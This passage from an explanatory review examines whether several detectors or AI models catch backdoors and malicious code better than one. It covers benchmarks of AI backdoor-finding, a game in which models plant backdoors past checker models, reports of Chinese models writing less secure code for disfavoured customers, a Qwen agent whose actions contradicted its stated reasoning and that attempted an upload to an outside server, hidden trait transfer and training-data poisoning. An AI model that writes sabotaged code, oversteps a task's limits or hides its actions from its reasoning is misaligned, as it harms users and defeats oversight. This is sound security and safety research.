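The samples in the 2008 study were also less varied than their number suggests. Some malware rewrites itself each time it spreads, so copies of the same program look like different files. Gashi and colleagues think that 1,054 of the 1,599 samples were probably copies of this kind, and sorted them into 81 families. VirusTotal also sends all the vendors the samples that few engines detect, so the test itself may have helped engines detect samples they had missed earlier in the month of repeated scans.

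Even when several engines missed a new sample, using them together helped, because their vendors usually took different lengths of time to write a signature for it. A user with several engines is at risk only until the fastest vendor responds. Bishop and colleagues consider this a separate benefit of diversity, which the earlier models of separately written programs did not cover. But it depends on somebody noticing the malware elsewhere, so it would offer little protection against a backdoor that exists in only one company's code.

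### Engines whose verdicts move together

A user can also get fewer independent verdicts than there are engines. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues tracked the verdicts of 65 VirusTotal engines on 14,423 files for more than a year, starting in August 2018. They found groups of engines whose verdicts on the same files changed in almost the same way over time. One group contained BitDefender, GData, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan, and the verdicts of these five also changed together in a smaller test on Android apps.

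Zhu and colleagues recommend treating such engines as "redundant votes" and giving each less weight. If five engines always agree, a rule that requires five alarms may in effect require only one. Of 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal, most ignored this problem and simply counted how many engines had flagged a file, and 50 considered a single alarm enough.

Some engines also tended to change their verdicts after certain other engines did. One vendor may be copying another, or, as Zhu and colleagues point out, both may be responding to the same outside source, such as a public blacklist, at different speeds. Either way, the later verdict adds little independent evidence.

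The researchers tested accuracy on 120 malicious and 236 harmless files that they had classified themselves. Requiring alarms from between two and 15 of the 65 engines worked well when the harmless files were ordinary ones. Requiring all nine high-reputation engines to agree missed about half of the malware.

The results were much worse when the harmless files included programs that the researchers had scrambled with commercial tools. Legitimate companies scramble code to protect trade secrets, but many engines treated scrambling as a sign of malice. With these files included, it was difficult to find a rule that got more than 90% of its alarms right without missing about half of the malware. Zhu and colleagues conclude that some engines do not analyse files in depth. Voting can't remove false positives that many engines raise for the same superficial reason.

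### Backdoors in compiled programs

Language models don't need a signature for each piece of malware, because they can try to work out what unfamiliar code does. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called BinaryAudit, described in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They added backdoors by hand to four open-source programs, including a web server and a remote-login program, and compiled the altered versions. They gave AI agents the executables and standard analysis tools, but no source code. In most tasks, an agent had to decide whether the program contained a backdoor and, if so, give the location of the function containing it.

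Compiled code is much harder to read than source code. Compiling removes the names that show what each part of a program is for and rearranges instructions to make the program run faster. Analysis tools can turn the result back into something like source code, but with meaningless names and a muddled structure. BinaryAudit left out programs written in Go because the free tools could not handle them properly.

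Grabowski and colleagues did not try hard to conceal the backdoors, and they think a skilled human analyst could have found them fairly easily. The best model in their first results, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of them. In 28% of tests on clean programs, models reported backdoors or other problems that did not exist.

Some of the errors were failures of judgment. In one task, Opus 4.6 found the planted code but decided it was a normal feature of the program. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake, reporting that an option in a clean program would let an attacker run any command, although the source code shows that the program only reads the option as a number. Agents also had trouble deciding where to look, since a backdoor may take up a dozen lines in a program with thousands of functions. Some used up their capacity studying harmless libraries.

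BinaryAudit's public leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 26 models and 33 tasks. These are some of the results.

| Model | Backdoors found | Clean programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | Not listed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, highest effort | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 18% | Not listed |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, standard effort | 9% | Not listed |

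GPT-5.2 Codex found five times as many backdoors at its highest reasoning setting as at its standard one, so giving one model more time to reason may help more than adding a second model. The leaderboard stops at GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the 49% reflects what models could do in early 2026, and current models may do better.

The false-positive rate of zero is encouraging but weak evidence, because the benchmark is small. Grabowski and colleagues want a practical detector to flag fewer than 0.001% of clean programs, because nearly all software is safe. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets this standard would take about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm. If 100 out of 100,000 programs contained backdoors, a detector with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates would find 49 of them and raise about 17,000 false alarms.

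The value of cross-checking depends mostly on whether different models find different backdoors, which we can't tell from their individual scores. Two models that each find 49% of backdoors could together find anywhere from 49% to 98%. Quesma ranks the models individually and gives no combined score for a pair. Any pair that included Gemini 3.1 Pro and raised an alarm whenever either model did would flag at least 17% of clean programs.

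### Malicious code in source form

Models do better when they can read the source code, especially if somebody has already narrowed down where to look. In *MALTOTAL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied malicious code in repositories, where developers keep and share their projects' files. In a pilot study, they gave 250 malicious projects in five programming languages to the model DeepSeek-V3, at three levels of detail.

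| What the model received | Too long to process | Missed among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The whole repository | 25.2% | 4.1% |
| Only files that use sensitive operations | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| A short excerpt with the malicious code | 0% | 0.5% |

The model failed on about 28% of whole repositories, counting those too long for it to process as failures. For JavaScript, the miss rate among repositories it could process fell from 16.3% with the whole repository to 2.0% with the excerpt. Irrelevant code apparently raised the miss rate even when the model could process the whole repository.

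The 0.5% figure comes from a test on excerpts chosen by people who already knew where the malicious code was. The test therefore measured how well the model judged suspicious code, not how well it could find such code. Every project was also malicious, so a model that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

Zhao and colleagues then built MalTotal, a system that selects the excerpts automatically. It looks for sensitive operations, such as running commands or sending data over a network, and gathers the code that leads up to each one. A language model then judges whether each excerpt is malicious. Across five programming languages, the system had an average F1 score of 93.1%. This score combines the share of malicious code that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. MalTotal beat eight existing detectors, and selecting excerpts reduced the text the model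 had to read by 94%.

The researchers also ran MalTotal on 120,000 GitHub repositories. It found 564 previously unreported malicious ones at a total cost of $338, or about 0.3 cents per repository scanned. This is good evidence that a language model can find malicious code without a vendor's signature for it. However, the F1 score doesn't show how many false alarms to expect in ordinary use, because that depends on how rare malicious code is among the projects examined.

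MalTotal may be less successful at finding a hidden flaw in otherwise useful code. Its pilot samples included spyware and programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency on a victim's computer. Such programs have to do something conspicuous, such as sending data to a stranger. A login function that accepts one extra password needs no unusual operation, so a search that starts from sensitive operations might never select it.

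### An abler author and a weaker checker

In the antivirus studies and BinaryAudit, people had written the malicious code. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used models both to write the malicious code and to look for it. An author model put a backdoor into a solution to a programming-contest problem, and a checker model inspected the program. The author model won if the program passed its ordinary tests, the backdoor worked and the checker did not flag it. The game follows earlier research on AI control (ways of using models safely even if they may be untrustworthy), in which experimenters had models plant backdoors in their answers to programming problems and measured how often other models detected them.

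Engels and colleagues compared each model's results with its general ability, as rated on a public website where people compare chatbots' answers. More capable models did better in both roles, but ability helped authors much more than checkers, so the checker's chances of winning fell as the author's lead in ability grew. Checkers started with an advantage, however, and even the strongest authors won little more than half of their games against the weakest checkers.

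More capable models won more often when writing backdoors because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the checker than those from weaker models. The backdoors were also simple, and many would have been obvious to a person, so the game may not show how well a strong model could hide a flaw in a large project.

Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trends to a larger gap in ability. They considered a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. For an author rated 400 points above the first checker, a lead that in chess means winning about ten games in eleven, they estimated a 10.0% chance that every check succeeds. They projected this figure from fitted lines, and nobody has observed it in practice.

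The trends relate success only to a model's ability, so they don't show whether a checker from another company would catch more backdoors than an equally capable model related to the one that wrote the code.

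## Models suspected of writing flawed code, and flaws that several models could share

In the detection tests described so far, people either planted the malicious code themselves or told a model to plant it. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, widely used Chinese models seemed to write less secure code for some customers than for others, although nobody had asked them to.

### Qwen3-Coder and the American customer

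Qwen3-Coder is a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone can run it on their own computers. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes a test by Hirundo, a company that modifies such models. Hirundo had a small version of Qwen3-Coder write the same web service more than a thousand times. The service had to let users register, log in and store a secret. Between runs, Hirundo changed only the phrase in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) that named the customer.

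Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public test of code security. It classed an app as hackable if at least one attack worked. It also counted the apps that let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets. These apps checked that a user had logged in, but not that the requested secret belonged to that user.

*Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026) gives the results for the original model and for a version that Hirundo retrained to remove its pro-Beijing political leanings.

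| Problem, and the two customers compared | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US defence contractor / Chinese defence contractor | 70% / 59% | 56% / 55% |
| Leaks secrets: Hong Kong democracy group / neutral customer | 47% / 37% | 26% / 30% |
| Hackable despite a request for secure code: US defence contractor / neutral customer | 74% / 59% | 49% / 48% |

The neutral prompts named either no customer or a local football fan club. Each model wrote 190 apps for each contractor, 190 for the Hong Kong group, and 380 for the neutral prompts. The last row covers only 70 apps for the US contractor and 140 for the neutral prompts.

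Luria describes the first gap as a 19% increase, which is 11 percentage points above the Chinese contractor's 59%. With 190 apps in each group, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 21 points, so the gap is probably real but could be small. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, notes that even in the better case more than half of the apps failed. Anyone using this model's code would need other checks, whoever the customer was.

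An automatic scanner would not have been enough. Hirundo tried Semgrep, which searches source code for known patterns of mistakes, with rules from Meta. According to Antipov, it flagged two of 1,840 apps, while BaxBench's attacks broke into 1,144. Other rules might do better, but a check missing from the code is hard to find by searching for suspicious lines.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) points out that Hirundo tested only one model on one task. Hirundo chose that task because it had shown the clearest gap among eleven in a small trial, so the result shows that such a gap can occur, but not that it is common. Hirundo's business is also evaluating and repairing models like this one. Antipov mentions an independent check that cast doubt on the findings, but the *Measurements* report had found no outside replication by 1 November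 and no response from the Qwen team.

### DeepSeek-R1 and three other Chinese models

A year earlier, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security firm CrowdStrike, described a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a large model from another Chinese company. CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent each combination to the model five times, for 30,250 requests. A second language model scored the security of the answers.

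DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when no customer was named, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, the model built a working website for Uyghurs but left out any login check, so anyone could open the page for managing accounts. Its websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

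Each description of the customer received only 250 answers. With 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, about three would look significantly worse by chance alone. But chance results would not cluster among groups that Beijing opposes, so the pattern is stronger evidence than any one figure. The lack of a full comparison with Western models is a bigger gap in the evidence. CrowdStrike publishes baseline rates (one of them 16%, according to Lawfare) for the two Western models it used as a comparison, but no figures for how the political phrases affected their code.

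An attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, reports no noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's trigger phrases and a control. This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result, because the trial used only 20 tasks with five answers each, and a trial of that size would miss a rise from 19% to 27% about seven times in ten. The grading model also rated about 85% of the code vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The researchers warned that they lacked a security background and that CrowdStrike had left out details they needed.

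*What's in America's Code?*, by the US government contractor Booz Allen, offers the best comparison between models. It tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the customer was a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, while those of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Claude did not rise. But the models refused so many requests that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs. If a model refuses different tasks for different customers, the remaining code does not allow a fair comparison.

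### Deliberate training or a side effect

The main argument for deliberate training is that the groups who get worse code, namely the US government, the Hong Kong democracy movement, Tibetans and Uyghurs, are all ones Beijing has reason to watch or weaken. Asking Qwen3-Coder for secure code did not close the gap. A modest statistical shift would also be easy to deny, because the same flaws appear in code written for everybody. Luria compares this behaviour to a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears.

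The flaws suggest that they were not deliberate sabotage. A backdoor gives its author a private way in, whereas an app that fails to check who owns a secret is open to every user, including criminals and rival governments. Booz Allen found many exploitable flaws but no backdoors. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code for a Tibetan financial institution was not even valid PHP, the language it was supposed to be in, while a saboteur would want code that works well enough for the victim to use it.

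CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code, and suggests the flaws were an accident. Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to take the government's side on political topics. The model may then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and produced worse work whenever they appeared. When narrow training changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, researchers call it emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike calls this explanation plausible but did not test it.

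Hirundo's retraining does not settle which of the two explanations is right. According to Antipov, the company says it used no programming tasks and none of the customer descriptions, yet the gaps in code security disappeared along with the political leanings. That suggests the gaps and the leanings are connected, but both explanations predict a connection. If somebody had deliberately tied bad code to political triggers, weakening the model's reaction to politics might also weaken the trigger.

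The retraining also reduced the share of hackable apps written for neutral customers who asked for secure code, from 59% to 48%, although there was no political bias against them to remove. In one other comparison, the retrained model still wrote significantly worse code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo suggests that the model had begun to react to the type of organisation instead of the country. The company concedes that its study cannot show whether anyone caused the original gap on purpose.

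### An attempted upload, replayed 64 times

An incident with another Alibaba model shows that the question can remain unanswered even when investigators have a record of every command. The Canadian AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on tasks that a security analyst might do, and asked it to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere had cut the test computer off from the internet.

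The destination and the mismatch between the model's reasoning and its actions look suspicious, but the test string was a placeholder with no value to a spy. Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and got a normal rule when it ran the same request again. The task may also have confused the model. According to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026), the rule had to catch malware that a file-transfer tool loads into a temporary folder, and the model's own commands involved the same folder and the same kind of tool. Cohere could not say whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, but researchers whom the news site TechCrunch consulted thought it was more likely left over from training.

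The security company Check Point then replayed the moment of the upload 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). The destination varied across the replays, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). This favours the innocent explanation, because a backdoor that reports to its author should keep using an address the author controls.

A backdoor could still exist even if 64 replays show no sign of it, because a behavior that occurs in one replay in a hundred has a 53% chance of never appearing in 64. More importantly, replays only measure what a model tends to do in a given situation, so they may not distinguish a habit that somebody trained into the model from one it picked up by accident. The developer's training records could show which it was, but an outside investigator does not have them.

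A customer who only wants to avoid insecure code may not care what causes it, but the cause matters more to someone choosing a second model as a checker, because it affects which other models are likely to share the flaw.

### How a second model could have the same flaw

The most direct way for models to share a flaw is to descend from the same base model. Companies often adapt somebody else's open-weight model and sell the result under their own name. Luria's examples include the coding model in the programming tool Cursor, which descends from Moonshot's Kimi, and Thomson Reuters' in-house model, which descends from Qwen. A buyer who pairs products from two American companies could therefore get two models derived from the same Chinese one.

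Traits of the base model can survive this adaptation. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) examined small models that decide which requests an AI system may answer. Perplexity and Cloudflare had each built one on Qwen. Both rated the need to restrict requests about China roughly 16 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than for comparable requests about other places. OpenAI's equivalent showed almost no difference. The study, also from Hirundo, concerns blocked requests rather than code, but it shows why different vendor names are weak evidence that two models are separate.

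A common base model can also let a hidden trait pass from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed every visible reference to them from the training data.

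The transfer worked mainly when both models had the same base model. Lists from a small OpenAI model affected copies of that model but not a Qwen model. So if a company trains a code checker on the output of the model it is supposed to check, using a different base model for the checker should block most of this hidden transfer. Inspecting the training data instead would not be enough, because a person may not be able to see anything wrong with it.

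Using a different base model does not always keep a bias from passing from one model to another. DeepSeek released a smaller model made by training Llama, an American base model from Meta, on DeepSeek-R1's answers. CrowdStrike found the same bias in this model as in DeepSeek-R1, often in a stronger form, but did not investigate how it was passed on. The answers may have contained political content that any model would learn from, in which case the owl experiments, where the content was invisible, would not apply. Either way, a buyer who used the Llama-based model to check DeepSeek-R1's code would have had a checker with the same bias, even though the two base models came from different countries.

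Two unrelated models can also learn the same flaw from public text, for example through poisoning, which means slipping text into a model's training data to change its behaviour. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size write gibberish in response to a particular phrase.

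The largest model in the experiment learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but poisoning it took no more documents, and these made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Researchers had commonly assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Since many developers collect text from the same public websites, one attacker could in principle affect several companies' models with one set of documents.

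That last step is an inference. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not test whether the documents would get past companies' filters. They also cautioned that the result might not hold for larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing code with a backdoor. Making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it write a working program with a hidden flaw.

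Attackers can also plant a backdoor later, when a company adapts a finished model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. A poisoned checkpoint endangers the models that descend from it, so a checker with a different base model should be safe. But a poisoned dataset endangers any model trained on it, so a company that adapts two unrelated models with the same in-house dataset could give both the same backdoor.

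Finally, models from different developers may share biases because the developers face similar pressures. Three of the four Chinese models in Booz Allen's study did worse for the US government, though they came from three companies. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, the rules that apply to all Chinese developers could have this effect without anyone coordinating it. But the effects differed greatly in size, and the fourth model showed none, so models from the same country do not necessarily share a flaw.

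Regeneration could fail in each of these cases. If two models both leave out the ownership check for an American customer, comparing their apps will not reveal the flaw. Unrelated models can also leave out the check by accident, as Qwen3-Coder did in 37% of its apps for neutral customers. If the flaw is deliberate, the checker must also not contain the matching backdoor, which is a more demanding condition, much like the one for a second compiler.

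Review might do better than regeneration, since a reviewer can notice that a check is missing. The model that CrowdStrike used for scoring gives some support for this, as it agreed with a human expert on 91% of 85 answers when identifying vulnerable code. But CrowdStrike had told it to look for security flaws, and a single expert supplied the right answers. Booz Allen also had its five models audit a small program with ten planted vulnerabilities under different customer identities, but its headline findings cover only the code that models wrote and the requests they refused. They don't show whether a model that writes worse code for a particular customer also reviews code less carefully for that customer.

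### What buyers can find out

Buyers can often learn which base model a product uses if its developer has announced it or published the weights. Open weights also let a buyer test a model privately, without the filters a company may add to its online service. When developers disclose nothing, unusually similar mistakes may suggest that two models are related, as with the Google and Writer models that almost always chose the same wrong answer. But two models that make different ordinary mistakes could still react to the same trigger.

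Training data is much harder to check. Published weights do not show what text a model was trained on. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. But a summary of the main sources would not expose 250 documents among billions, and the developer may not know about them either.

The remaining option is to test the model. CrowdStrike advises companies to do this in the setting where they plan to use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. A buyer could give a model the same task many times and change only the customer, as the three studies did. But Booz Allen says that most companies' acceptance tests run each prompt once, which cannot reveal a difference in averages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between Qwen3-Coder's apps for the two defence contractors, a buyer would need about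 290 apps for each customer.

Such a test also covers only the triggers that testers think to try. Political bias was a natural thing to look for in Chinese models, which CrowdStrike acknowledges made it easier to find. An attacker who poisons a dataset can choose a trigger phrase that no tester would guess.
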